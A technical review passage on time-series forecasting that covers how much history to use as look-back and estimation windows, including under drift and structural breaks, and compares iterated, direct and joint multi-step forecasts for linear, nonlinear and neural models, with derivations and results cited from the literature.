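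How much a longer window helps depends on what information it adds. In *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026), extending the window from 6 to 24 hours reduced TimesFM's error for solar power from 4.28% to 3.71%, because a full day shows the daily cycle. For electricity demand, extending the window beyond 12 hours helped little.

Pichler, Podest and colleagues (2026), in *Time Series Foundation Models on the Edge*, tested the limits of this advantage with nine pretrained models and ten forecasting tasks whose series have more than 50,000 values. The table shows average skill scores for five of the models. A score of zero means no better than repeating the last seasonal cycle:

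| Model | Longest window in training | 512 values | About 2,000 | About 8,000 | About 16,000 | About 48,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 2,048 | 34.9 | 37.0 | −60.8 | −70.6 | −75.8 |
| Toto-2.0-2.5B | 4,096 | 35.7 | 38.0 | 37.8 | 38.0 | 37.8 |
| Chronos-2 | 8,192 | 43.6 | 47.6 | 47.2 | 39.2 | −60.5 |
| TiRex-2 | 8,192 | 43.7 | 45.6 | 45.5 | 45.3 | 45.3 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 16,256 | 31.5 | 31.7 | 34.0 | 34.8 | 25.5 |

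Windows as long as those that hurt PatchTST did little harm to models trained on windows of that length. Seven of the nine models had trained on windows of at least 4,096 values. When their windows grew from about 2,000 values to about 4,000, six improved by 0.2 to 2.1 points, and TiRex-2 got worse by 1.4 points.

No model's average score improved once the input exceeded the longest window in its training, and most scores eventually became much worse. The network was handling longer inputs than it had learned to use. This loss is not estimation error on the new series, because the weights do not change. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Building Energy Systems using Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) found the same problem with an earlier version of TimesFM, which had trained on at most 512 values. When the model forecast the occupancy of an office building, accuracy improved up to 480 past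 values, but the error was very large at 1,920.

Only TiRex-2 kept its accuracy when given the complete series. Pichler and colleagues suggest that a new component in its recurrent network may explain this, but the model's size, training data and training window also changed from the previous version. Five of the ten tasks involve electricity prices, each with only one series, so the averages may not apply to other kinds of data.

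The best window can also differ between pretrained models on the same data. In Brini's volatility forecasts, TimesFM 2.5 was most accurate at the daily and weekly horizons with 1,000 days of history, the longest window he tried, while Sundial did best with about 512.

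## Choosing how much history to estimate from

In a stable process, every additional observation reduces estimation error, so a forecaster should fit the coefficients to the whole history. In a changing process, old observations also pull the estimates towards values that no longer hold, so the forecaster has to choose an estimation window, the stretch of history used to fit the coefficients. This is separate from the look-back window, which supplies the inputs for a single forecast.

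When the coefficients change over time, the forecast error has a fourth part, the non-stationarity error. Least squares on a window of $w$ observations estimates roughly the average of the coefficients that held during the window. The non-stationarity error is the mean square of the forecast error caused by the gap between that average and the current limiting coefficients. Estimation error now comes from the scatter of the estimates around the window's average.

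### A rule for steady drift

Suppose the coefficients change by the same small vector $g$ every period. The observations in the window are about $w/2$ periods old on average, so the estimates lag behind the current coefficients by about $gw/2$. With inputs $x$, this changes the forecast by $(w/2)\,g^\top x$. Write $\delta^2=E(g^\top x)^2$ for the mean squared drift of the forecast rule per period. Adding the usual estimation error of $p\sigma^2/w$ gives the cost of a window:

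$$C(w)=\frac{p\,\sigma^2}{w}+\frac{\delta^2w^2}{4}.$$

The derivative, $-p\sigma^2/w^2+\delta^2w/2$, is zero at

$$w^*=\left(\frac{2p\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

With $\sigma^2=1$ and $\delta^2=0.000001$, the best window is about 126 observations for one coefficient and 252 for eight. In a first-order autoregression with a coefficient near 0.5, this value of $\delta^2$ means that the coefficient drifts by about 0.0009 per period, or 0.11 over the 126 observations. Drift this slow would be hard to see in the data, yet it makes forecasts estimated from a longer window less accurate.

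At the best window, estimation error is twice the non-stationarity error. With one coefficient, they are 0.008 and 0.004. Halving the window raises their sum by 42%, and doubling it raises the sum by 67%. The window depends on $\delta^2$ through a cube root, so a forecaster who misjudges $\delta^2$ by a factor of eight gets the window wrong by only a factor of two.

The rule assumes that the drift keeps its direction and speed, that the input covariances stay about the same throughout the window, and that the window is much longer than the number of coefficients. It also holds $\delta^2$ fixed when comparing models of different sizes. If the inputs are uncorrelated and every additional coefficient drifts as much as the first, $\delta^2$ grows in proportion to $p$, and the best window is the same for every $p$.

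A forecaster could instead fit a straight line to each coefficient's path within the window and use the line's value at the end. This removes the error from steady drift. However, it doubles the number of coefficients, and estimates at the end of a fitted line are imprecise, so estimation error becomes $4p\sigma^2/w$. The method beats the best ordinary window only if the drift stays linear for more than about $2.7\,w^*$ observations, or 336 in the one-coefficient example.

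Coefficients may also change without a fixed direction. If they follow a random walk in which each step changes the forecast rule by a mean square of $\tau^2$, the steps partly cancel and the non-stationarity error is only about $\tau^2w/3$. The best window is then $\sqrt{3p\sigma^2/\tau^2}$, which is about 1,730 observations for one coefficient if $\tau^2$ is also 0.000001. The best window can therefore differ greatly for the same average change per period, depending on whether the changes accumulate or partly cancel.

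*Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich, 2011) shows that when the mean of a series follows a random walk, the best weights decline geometrically with age, as in exponential smoothing. If the standard deviation of each step is 5% of that of the shocks, the weights fall by about 5% per period. The best equal-weight window is then about 35 observations, and its excess error is about 15% higher than that of the geometric weights.

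### After a single break

A sudden break differs from steady drift because the damage from old data levels off. Suppose the coefficients changed once, $m$ observations ago, and write $D^2$ for the mean squared change in the forecast rule. A window longer than $m$ contains a share $(w-m)/w$ of pre-break data, so its cost is

$$\frac{p\,\sigma^2}{w}+D^2\left(\frac{w-m}{w}\right)^2 .$$

For a break in the mean, this is the formula that Pesaran and Pick (2011) derive in *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*. However long the window, the second term cannot exceed $D^2$, whereas under steady drift it grows without limit. Minimising the cost gives

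$$w^*=\frac{m}{1-p\sigma^2/(2mD^2)},$$

unless the formula gives a negative number or more than the available history, in which case the forecaster should use everything. The best window always includes some pre-break data. The table shows the case of one coefficient, 500 observations before the break, unit innovation variance and $D^2=0.04$, a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation:

| Observations since the break | Best window | Excess error, best window | Excess error, post-break data only | Excess error, all data |
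|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | All 510 | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.040 |
| 20 | 53 | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.039 |
| 50 | 67 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 114 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.029 |

Just after the break, there are too few new observations to estimate the new mean well, so the full-sample estimate is better despite its bias. With eight coefficients and the same $D^2$, the full sample would still be best 50 observations after the break.

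Weighting the data works better than cutting off older observations. With 50 observations since the break, the formula of Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich gives each older observation 1/21 of the weight of a recent one and reduces the excess error from 0.018 to 0.014. With several breaks, the latest regime may not get the largest weight, because data from an early regime can offset an opposite bias from the regime in between.

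In *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, Pesaran and Timmermann (2007) make the general case for using pre-break data. They split the mean squared forecast error of a regression with several inputs into noise, squared bias and an efficiency term. They show that the best share of pre-break data is larger when the break is small, when it is recent, and when the shocks became more variable after it, which makes the old data less noisy than the new.

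Their proofs assume that the inputs are independent of all past and future shocks, which rules out lagged values of the series as inputs. Under that assumption, starting the window earlier always increases the squared bias, but in an autoregression it may not. For example, if the coefficient fell from 0.9 to 0.7, an estimate from a short post-break sample is too low on average, and including some older observations can reduce this bias by raising the estimate.

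### When the break is unknown

These formulas require the date and size of the break. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of a forecaster who knows only that the mean may have shifted halfway through 500 observations. The recent half has estimation error $\sigma^2/250$, and the full sample has $\sigma^2/500$ plus a quarter of the squared shift, so the recent half is better if the shift exceeds 0.09 standard deviations. But 0.09 is also the standard error of the difference between the two halves' averages, so the forecaster cannot reliably tell from the data whether the true shift exceeds that threshold.

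For other break dates too, post-break data give better forecasts than the full sample once the true shift in the mean exceeds one standard error of its estimate. If the date is also unknown, the forecaster may cut the sample in the wrong place, so the break has to be larger before modelling it helps. *Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?* (2017) describes the required size as very large. Boot and Pick (2020), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, therefore test whether allowing for a break would improve the forecast, rather than whether a break occurred.

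Pesaran and Timmermann compare several practical methods. Cross-validation reserves the last part of the sample, forecasts it from windows with different starting dates, and picks the starting date that gives the smallest forecast error. Pooling averages the forecasts from all the windows. A third method estimates the break, then applies the formula for the best share of old data.

The simulations used 5,000 samples of 100 or 200 observations from a two-variable system with one lag. When an autoregressive coefficient fell from 0.9 to 0.7, cross-validation and pooling did nearly as well as methods given the break date. Without a break, cross-validation and pooling increased the mean squared error by only two or three percent. Large breaks in the other variable's coefficient were easier to date, and estimating the date first worked better for them.

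The formula-based method was usually slightly worse than discarding the pre-break data. Pesaran and Timmermann attribute this to errors in the estimated date and size of the break. So even when old data could in theory improve the forecasts, a method designed to use them can make the forecasts worse.

Pesaran and Pick explain why pooling works. Recent observations appear in every window and old ones only in the longest, so pooling gives older data less weight without any estimate of a break. For 100 observations with a shift in the mean ten periods before the end, pooling windows of 5 to 100 observations changes the mean squared error as follows, compared with using all the data:

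| Shift, in standard deviations | Reduction in error, as a share of the noise |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.5% |
| 0.4 | 4.3% |
| 1 | 30.9% |

For weekly returns on 20 equity index futures, pooling had the lowest average error among the methods tested, although many of the differences were not statistically significant. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich forecast GDP in nine industrial economies from the slope of the yield curve, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Forecasts based on estimated break dates did poorly. Exponential smoothing and weights that averaged over possible break dates did much better than equal weights.

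No method is best in all these cases, and *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) concludes that none yet seems fully satisfactory. It also notes that the full sample may be best for deciding which predictors to include, even when a shorter window is better for estimating their coefficients.

### Rolling windows under gradual change

A rolling window has a fixed length and drops the oldest observation whenever a new one arrives. Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2017) prove in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters* that when the coefficients change smoothly, the best window length grows like $T^{2/3}$, where $T$ is the length of the whole sample.

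The cube-root rule gives the same rate. In their theory, a longer sample has more observations along the same path of coefficients, so the drift per observation shrinks like $1/T$ and $\delta^2$ like $1/T^2$. With ten times as many observations, the best window contains 4.6 times as many observations but covers less than half as much of the path.

To choose the window length, Inoue and colleagues fit a regression with linearly changing coefficients to a long pilot window. They then choose the shorter window whose ordinary least-squares forecast is closest to that regression's forecast. Their theory allows lagged values as inputs and covers direct forecasts at any fixed horizon, but it excludes series with unit roots. It also requires one window for all coefficients, even if some drift faster than others.

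Inoue and colleagues applied the method to US quarterly data, with forecasts from 1984 to 2014. Compared with a fixed window of 40 quarters, it often improved one-quarter forecasts of output growth, reducing the root mean squared error by 1.3% to 7.7%. It hardly helped with inflation at short horizons. Stability tests found changing coefficients in the output models but not in the inflation models, which fits the theory. The method did less well in the 2007–09 recession, which Inoue and colleagues suggest may be due to an outlier.

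*Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019) found a clearer trade-off for monthly inflation. Accuracy improved greatly as the window grew from 60 to 120 months, and windows of 120 to 240 months worked best. In another experiment, 125 observations were too few, but any window from 250 to 1,000 gave almost the same error, so the best window was hard to identify and choosing it precisely mattered little.

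*Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (Djogbenou, 2026) extends the method to models whose predictors are a few common factors estimated from many series. The error in the coefficients is of order $1/\sqrt w+w/T$. Squaring the two terms gives the same rates as the estimation and non-stationarity errors in the simple rule. Estimating the factors adds a further error, which also depends on the window.

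### Several steps ahead

The best window can depend on the forecasting method. Iterating a first-order autoregression multiplies a small coefficient error by the same factor, whether the error comes from sampling or from drift. The forecast errors from these two sources therefore grow or shrink together, and the best window is about the same at every horizon that is short relative to the window.

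A direct regression has the same non-stationarity error as an iterated forecast but more estimation error, so it needs a longer window. With a coefficient near 0.9 and a known mean, the best direct window is about 28% longer than the best iterated window at ten steps and 85% longer at twenty. Even when each method uses its best window, the direct forecast's excess error at ten steps is about 63% higher than the iterated forecast's.

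That calculation assumes a correct one-step model at every date. Hännikäinen (2018, *Multi-step forecasting in the presence of breaks*) likewise found in simulations that iterated autoregressive forecasts were typically more accurate than the alternatives in unstable conditions, especially when the breaks were small.

### Choosing the model and the window together

A larger model generally needs more data, but a longer window contains more outdated data, so the forecaster should choose model size and window length together. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025, revised August 2026) derives an error bound for this joint choice.

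Let $\mathcal F$ be a class of models, such as all linear models with certain inputs, and fit one of them by least squares to the last $w$ periods. Let $B_w$ be the number of observations in those periods, $P_s$ the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes in period $s$, and $P_t$ the current one. With probability at least $1-q$, the fitted model's mean squared error in excess of the noise is at most a constant times

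$$\underbrace{\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\mathcal E_t(f)}_{\text{misspecification}}+\underbrace{M^2\left(r_w(\mathcal F)+\frac{\ln(1/q)}{B_w}\right)}_{\text{statistical uncertainty}}+\underbrace{M^2\max_{t-w\le s<t}\mathrm{TV}(P_s,P_t)}_{\text{non-stationarity}} .$$

Here $\mathcal E_t(f)$ is the excess error of model $f$ under current conditions, and $M$ is a limit on the size of outcomes and forecasts. The first term is the approximation error of the best model in the class. The complexity $r_w(\mathcal F)$ measures how easily the class can fit random noise. For a linear model with $p$ coefficients, it is at most a constant times $p/B_w$, like the usual rule for estimation error. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The bound uses the period in the window that differs most from the present.

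Capponi and colleagues illustrate the bound with a slope that changes by $\eta$ per period and a fixed nonlinear component of size $\gamma$. A linear model misses the nonlinear component, while a flexible kernel model can learn it but needs more data:

| Model | Misspecification | Statistical uncertainty | Non-stationarity | Best window | Bound at the best window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $\gamma^2$ | $1/w$ | $w\eta$ | $\eta^{-1/2}$ | $\gamma^2+\eta^{1/2}$ |
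| Kernel | 0 | $w^{-2/3}$ | $w\eta$ | $\eta^{-3/5}$ | $\eta^{2/5}$ |

The entries leave out constants. The flexible model has the longer best window, and its bound is lower only if the drift is below roughly $\gamma^5$. Halving the nonlinear component therefore divides this threshold by 32. Large models can be worthwhile in stable conditions, as the "virtue of complexity" literature argues, but still do worse than a linear model when the relationship changes quickly.

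The linear model's best window is shorter here than the $\eta^{-2/3}$ given by the cube-root rule. For a slope that drifts steadily, the actual non-stationarity error is proportional to $(w\eta)^2$, so the bound overstates it when $w\eta$ is small. The bound has to cover worse cases, such as a relationship that changes completely for a small share $V$ of inputs and not at all for the rest. In that case, the error is proportional to $V$ itself. Capponi and colleagues prove that no estimator can avoid an error of this order in the worst case.

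Since a forecaster cannot observe these distances, Capponi and colleagues propose a selection method called ATOMS. It fits many combinations of model and training window, then runs a tournament that compares the fitted models in pairs on data held out from training. For each comparison, it chooses how much held-out history to use. A longer stretch reduces random error, but ATOMS penalises it if its result differs from those of shorter stretches by more than chance would explain. Capponi and colleagues prove that the chosen model's error is close to the smallest bound available from any combination, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

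They tested ATOMS on the returns of 17 US industry portfolios from January 1990 to November 2016, using 129 predictors. The candidates were three kinds of regularised linear regression and random forests, which average many decision trees, with training windows from one month to all available history. In each month, 80% of trading days went to training and 20% to validation. The table gives the out-of-sample $R^2$, the proportional reduction in squared error compared with a forecast of zero, averaged over the industries:

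| Method | 1990–2016 | 1990 recession | 2001 recession | 2007–09 recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMS | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| Last 32 months for validation | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 |
| Last 128 months for validation | 0.041 | −0.031 | 0.123 | 0.035 |
| All history for validation | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 |
| Cross-validation on 36 months | 0.035 | −0.009 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
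| Two-state regime-switching model | −0.026 | −0.441 | 0.081 | −0.008 |

Over the full period, ATOMS had an $R^2$ 14% (0.6 percentage points) higher than the best fixed window. A portfolio built from its forecasts had an average monthly Sharpe ratio (mean return divided by its standard deviation) of 0.33, compared with 0.30 for the best fixed window.

The fixed windows in this comparison are validation windows. The benchmarks that used them chose from the same models and training windows as ATOMS, so the 14% measures the gain from adapting the validation history, not the gain over a fixed estimation window. ATOMS had a clear advantage in the 1990 recession, but that period lasted only five months. In the other two recessions, it led the best fixed window by just 0.002.

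The best fixed validation window was 32 months in the 1990 recession, 128 months in the 2001 recession and all history in the 2007–09 recession, so using only recent data is not always best, even in a recession. Capponi and colleagues suggest that an earlier crisis may resemble the current one more than the calm months just before it do.

A simpler comparison of three models is more relevant to the choice of estimation window. In all three recessions, a ridge regression fitted to the last 64 months beat a random forest fitted to all history in more than half of the industries. In several other years, including 1994, 1996 and 2003, a random forest fitted to 64 months beat one fitted to all history in at least half of the industries. The second comparison isolates the effect of the window because both models are random forests.

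The theory assumes that observations are independent both within and across periods, although their distribution may change between periods. An autoregression violates this assumption because each outcome becomes an input for later ones. Capponi and colleagues show that the results still apply if the observations are independent given an underlying market state, and they leave more general dependence to future work. The bound also covers only models fitted to the outcome they predict, so it does not apply to iterated forecasts.

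## Nonlinear and neural forecasters

In a linear autoregression with known coefficients, iterating the one-step forecast gives the best forecast at every horizon. If the next value is instead a nonlinear function of the current one, as it is in most neural networks, iteration has approximation error from the second step onwards, even if the forecaster knows the function exactly.

### What iteration misses

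Suppose $y_{t+1}=f(y_t)+\varepsilon_{t+1}$, where $f$ is a smooth curve. The best one-step forecast is $m=f(y_t)$, and the iterated two-step forecast is $f(m)$. But the next value will be $m$ plus a shock, so the best two-step forecast is the average of $f(m+\varepsilon)$ over all possible shocks. Near $m$, the curve is approximately

$$f(m+\varepsilon)\approx f(m)+\varepsilon f'(m)+\tfrac12\varepsilon^2 f''(m).$$

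The shock averages zero and its square averages $\sigma^2$, so the best forecast is about

$$f(m)+\tfrac12\sigma^2 f''(m).$$

Ben Taieb and Atiya derive this result for a rule with any number of lags, taking the derivatives with respect to the latest value. The iterated forecast omits the second term, which is half the noise variance times the curvature. If the curve bends downwards at $m$, the shocks lower the average outcome and the iterated forecast is too high. The approximation error is the average square of the omitted term, $\tfrac14\sigma^4 f''(m)^2$. More data cannot reduce this error, because it remains even when $f$ is known.

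Curvature also raises the noise. For normal shocks, the two-step noise is about

$$\sigma^2\big(1+f'(m)^2\big)+\tfrac12\sigma^4 f''(m)^2 .$$

The last term is twice the approximation error from iterating, so to this order of approximation that error is always less than half the two-step noise.

For a quadratic curve, the formula for the missing term is exact. Take

$$y_{t+1}=1-\tfrac12y_t^2+\varepsilon_{t+1},$$

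with shocks of $+0.5$ or $-0.5$, equally likely. The shock variance is 0.25 and the curvature is −1, so the missing term is −0.125. If the latest value is 1, the one-step forecast is 0.5 and the iterated two-step forecast is $1-\tfrac12(0.5)^2=0.875$. The next value will actually be 0 or 1. From 0 the rule gives 1, and from 1 it gives 0.5, so the best two-step forecast is 0.75. Continuing in the same way gives:

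| Horizon | Best forecast | Iterated forecast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.563 | 0.617 | 0.055 |
| 4 | 0.621 | 0.810 | 0.188 |
| 5 | 0.599 | 0.672 | 0.073 |
| 6 | 0.609 | 0.774 | 0.165 |
| Limit | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 |

The difference goes up and down because the curve slopes downwards here. A forecast that is too high at one step lowers the next forecast, which offsets part of the new curvature error.

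The iterated forecast settles at 0.73, the value that the rule maps to itself, while the mean of the series is about 0.61. The approximation error therefore approaches about 0.016, or 4% of the variance. For a stationary linear series, this error would approach zero at long horizons.

The best two-step forecast in this example is $0.375+0.5y_t^2-0.125y_t^4$. A direct regression on $y_t$ and $y_t^2$ cannot reproduce the fourth-power term, but that term is nearly quadratic over the range where most values fall, so the direct forecast's approximation error is only about 0.001, compared with 0.016 for iteration.

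The second-order formula fails when the shocks are large relative to the bends in the curve. Chen, Yang and Hafner (2004), in *Nonparametric multistep-ahead prediction in time series analysis*, use the rule $y_{t+1}=\sin(\pi y_t/2)+\varepsilon_{t+1}$ with unit shock variance. The best two-step forecast is the iterated one multiplied by $e^{-\pi^2/8}\approx0.29$, but the second-order formula gives a multiplier of −0.23, which has the wrong sign. Iterating the true function gives forecasts more than three times as large as the best ones, and its approximation error is about six times that of always forecasting zero, the mean of the series.

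### Averaging over possible paths

A forecaster can remove the curvature error by simulation. The forecaster starts from the latest value, draws a shock, adds it to the one-step forecast, applies the rule to the result, and repeats up to the horizon. The average of many simulated paths converges to the best forecast at any horizon if the rule and the shock distribution are both correct. Forecasters often draw the shocks from the fitted model's residuals.

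Using only a few paths adds random error. In the quadratic example with a latest value of 1, a single two-step path has variance 0.3125, so it takes more than 20 paths to beat plain iteration. Leaving out the final shock, which has mean zero, lowers the variance to 0.0625 and the break-even number of paths to four.

Chen and colleagues propose a method that needs no simulated shocks. First, they estimate the one-step rule by local averaging, which predicts from past dates with similar values. They then replace each observed $y_{t+2}$ with the fitted one-step forecast from the observed $y_{t+1}$, and average these forecasts over dates when $y_t$ was close to the series' current value. The observed $y_{t+1}$ already contain real shocks, so the averaging accounts for the rule's curvature.

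Direct local averaging has the same large-sample limit but a larger estimation error, because the observed $y_{t+2}$ contain a second shock that the replacements leave out. Write $u^2$ for the variance of $f(y_{t+1})$ given $y_t$, and $v^2$ for the variance of the second shock. With one lag, the two-stage method multiplies the large-sample mean squared error of the estimated forecast by about

$$\left(\frac{u^2}{u^2+v^2}\right)^{4/5}.$$

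In the sine example this factor is 0.39. In 200 simulated series of 300 observations, the median ratio was between 0.58 and 0.87, depending on how smooth the first-stage estimate was. With 1,000 observations it was between 0.31 and 0.56.

The gain depends on using enough lags. If $y_{t+2}$ depends on $y_t$ as well as on $y_{t+1}$, a first stage with one lag is wrong, and so is the two-step forecast. Direct averaging does not have this problem. This is the same trade-off as the one between iterated and direct linear models.

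### How slopes carry errors forward

Besides missing the curvature term, an iterated forecast passes on every error in the fitted curve. If the first forecast is wrong by a small amount $\delta$, the second is wrong by about $\delta f'(m)$, plus the fitted curve's error at $m$. After $h$ steps, the first error has been multiplied by the slopes at all the intermediate forecasts. Slopes between −1 and 1 shrink it, as in a stationary first-order autoregression.

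Sampling error in the fitted curve also affects the bias caused by curvature. If the fitted curve has no systematic error but varies between samples with variance $\eta^2$, the formula of Ben Taieb and Atiya gives a two-step bias of about $\tfrac12(\eta^2-\sigma^2)f''$, where $\sigma^2$ is the shock variance. The two terms have opposite signs, so sampling variation offsets part of the curvature error in this case, although Ben Taieb and Atiya conclude that high variance tends to make the bias worse. The offset occurs because putting a randomly varying forecast into a curve has the same average effect as adding shocks. With ten coefficients and 100 observations, $\eta^2$ is about a tenth of $\sigma^2$, so the offset is about 10%.

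In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. The rule $y_{t+1}=1-2y_t^2$, with no shocks, keeps the series between −1 and 1 but doubles a small error at each step on average. After ten steps, an error of 0.001 becomes about as large as the series. The iterated forecast is then nearly unrelated to the outcome, and its mean squared error is about twice the variance of the series.

Forecasting the mean would halve that error. A direct model fitted ten steps ahead will probably do little better than the mean, because the exact ten-step function is a polynomial of degree 1,024. The series has no statistical noise. Someone who knew the rule and the latest value exactly could forecast it perfectly, so all of the error comes from approximation or estimation.

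Green and colleagues use the delta method, as in the linear case, to summarise the growth of estimation error in an amplification factor. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the one-step coefficient estimates, and let $Q$ contain the average products of the model's inputs. The matrix $J_h$ holds the derivatives of the $h$-step coefficients with respect to the one-step ones, and $\tilde Q$ contains the average products of the inputs that appear after iteration, such as powers and products of past values. The factor is

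$$T_h=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(J_h\Sigma J_h^\top\tilde Q)}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma Q)},$$

and the $h$-step estimation variance is approximately $T_h$ times the one-step variance. For a first-order linear autoregression, this gives the earlier result, $h^2\phi^{2(h-1)}$.

When the rule is a curve, the factor depends on which values the series takes most often. Suppose the forecaster knows that the rule has the form $1-by_t^2$ and estimates only $b$. In the series with $b=0.5$ and shocks of $\pm0.5$, the two-step factor is about 0.2, so iteration reduces the estimation error. In the chaotic series with $b=2$, the factor is about 14.

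Green and colleagues checked the formula on linear two-lag models, where it closely predicted forecast variance when measurement error was small. With more measurement error, the least-squares coefficients converged to the wrong values and the formula became less accurate. They leave the full derivation for neural networks to future work.

### When iteration expresses more

Unlike a linear model, a nonlinear one can have less approximation error when iterated than when fitted directly, because applying a curve twice produces terms that the original formula does not contain. Green and colleagues give the example

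$$\hat y_{t+1}=b_1y_t+b_2y_{t-1}+b_3y_ty_{t-1}.$$

Iterating it to two steps gives

$$\hat y_{t+2}=(b_1^2+b_2)y_t+b_1b_2y_{t-1}+b_3(b_1+b_2)y_ty_{t-1}+b_1b_3y_t^2+b_3^2y_t^2y_{t-1}.$$

A direct model of the original form has only the first three terms. The iterated model has five terms but only three free coefficients, so its five weights cannot vary independently. Each method can produce forecasts that the other cannot, and which has the smaller approximation error depends on the series.

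If the one-step formula is correct, iteration is exact at two steps because the formula is linear in the latest value and so has no curvature term. The direct model misses the terms in $y_t^2$ and $y_t^2y_{t-1}$. At three steps, iteration also has an error, because the forecast involves the product of two future values that share a shock. Multiplying their separate forecasts omits their covariance, $(b_1+b_3y_t)\sigma^2$.

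Green and colleagues looked for the same effect in real data using ETTm1, a standard dataset of electricity transformer readings. They forecast two steps ahead from 50 past values, using networks with one hidden layer of only two units, and trained each network from 50 random starting points at every sample size. The networks were so small that more data eventually stopped improving them. Beyond that point, the iterated network had a lower error than the direct one on both training and test data, which suggests a smaller approximation error. The iterated network's test error also varied more between runs at every sample size.

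The comparison differs from the usual one in two ways. The iterated network was trained on its two-step error, so the result does not apply to a network trained one step ahead and then iterated. The reported "variance" is the spread of the test error across random starting points, not the variance of the forecasts across samples. The lower error is still what one would expect from the algebra. The two networks have almost the same number of weights, 105 and 108, but the iterated one applies its hidden layer twice.

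### Early simulations with neural networks

Ben Taieb and Atiya measured bias and variance for several forecasting methods in a simulation study. They simulated data from a linear process, a process that switched smoothly between two regimes, and a small neural network fitted to sunspot counts. For each process they generated 2,000 series of 50, 100 or 400 observations. They then fitted small neural networks and nearest-neighbour models, which average the outcomes that followed similar past values.

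Iterated forecasts generally had the highest variance, and their bias was sometimes the lowest and sometimes among the highest. Iterated neural networks did well on the linear and neural-network processes, which they could represent. Except on the linear process, iterated forecasts performed worse relative to the other methods as the series became longer.

Direct forecasts improved relative to the others with more data and generally had the lowest bias at 400 observations. They often had high variance with neural networks. Ben Taieb and Atiya attribute the weakness of direct forecasts in short series partly to the loss of $h-1$ training examples at horizon $h$. This loss can explain only part of the weakness, since a series of 50 observations loses nine examples at ten steps.

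They also tested joint models, which forecast all horizons together. These generally had lower variance but high bias at the first few horizons. Long-horizon errors are usually larger, so they dominate the average error that training minimises. Training each horizon with only its two neighbours kept much of the reduction in variance with less bias, and they recommended this compromise for most conditions.

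A more recent test by Somalwar and colleagues shows another way to deal with curvature. Their system has two components:

$$p_{t+1}=0.9\,p_t+\text{shock},\qquad q_{t+1}=0.9\,(q_t-p_t^2)+\text{shock}.$$

The results are averages over 200 datasets of 300 observations each, and the forecast length ranged from 5 to 25 steps. When each observation included $p$, $q$ and $p^2$, the one-step model had the lowest error and the direct model the highest. When each observation included only $q$, measured with error, the order reversed. Both orders match the paper's results for linear systems.

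The fitted models in this test are linear in the variables the forecaster observes, so the test does not involve iterating a nonlinear function. Including $p^2$ as a separate series removes the curvature error. The expected next value of $p^2$ is $0.81p_t^2$ plus the shock variance, which a linear regression with a constant can fit. A forecaster who instead squared the forecast of $p$ would leave out the shock variance.

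### Sharing parameters across horizons

A joint model lowers estimation error only if its horizons share coefficients. In a linear model with separate weights for each horizon, minimising the summed squared error gives the same forecasts as fitting each horizon separately. A neural network can use the same hidden layer for all horizons to turn the past values into a few features, then apply separately learned output weights for each horizon.

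Ben Taieb and Atiya illustrate the benefit of a joint network by counting training errors per weight. With 50 observations, two inputs and two hidden units, a direct ten-step network has 39 training errors for 9 weights, or 4.3 per weight. A joint network for ten horizons has 390 for 36 weights, or 10.8 per weight.

This count overstates the gain because forecasts for neighbouring horizons share most of their shocks, so their errors are correlated. Wolff, Zackrone and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Horizon Forecasting*, replace it with a measure of effective information. Let $K(h,h')$ be the correlation between the contributions of horizons $h$ and $h'$ to the estimation of the shared coefficients. Training on $H$ horizons is then worth

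$$\frac{H^2}{\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{h'=1}^{H}K(h,h')}$$

independent horizons, and the estimation variance falls in inverse proportion. If all horizons are perfectly correlated, this equals 1 and sharing gains nothing. If they are independent, it equals $H$. If the correlation is $0.8^{|h-h'|}$, ten horizons are worth about 1.84, so sharing lowers the estimation variance by 46%.

Wolff and colleagues, who include Ben Taieb, also propose a model that shares more. It has a set of curves $\phi_k$ that depend only on the horizon, and the history determines how much weight each curve gets:

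$$\hat y_{t+h}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k(\text{history})\,\phi_k(h).$$

They prove that training over a continuous range of horizons gives more effective information than training on whole-number horizons. But in the ten-horizon example, the continuous range is equivalent to 1.86 independent horizons, only 1% more than the whole-number horizons give. They also trained their models only on whole-number horizons, so the theorem cannot explain why this model outperformed joint models. A more likely reason is that a limited set of curves restricts how the forecasts can vary with the horizon.

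That restriction could also add approximation error. Enough curves can provably approximate any continuous pattern of forecasts, but a particular model may have too few. In tests on periodic series, the root mean squared error fell from 0.665 with two curves to 0.641 with four, and using up to 32 brought no further improvement at the horizons used for training.

A later study repeated the bias and variance measurements on the same three processes, using 80 training samples of eight series each. On the linear process, the direct, joint and shared-curve models all had almost no bias, and the shared-curve model had the lowest variance. At the highest noise level, its variance was about 40% to 55% lower than the direct model's on all three processes. It also had the lowest total error on the two nonlinear processes, but iteration had a lower total error on the linear one.

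Iteration had a visible bias on the process that switches between regimes. Errors in the fitted curve, carried forward from step to step, are a more plausible cause than the missing curvature term, which is too small to explain the bias. The shocks have a standard deviation of only 0.01, so at two steps the missing term adds less than 0.1% to the noise.

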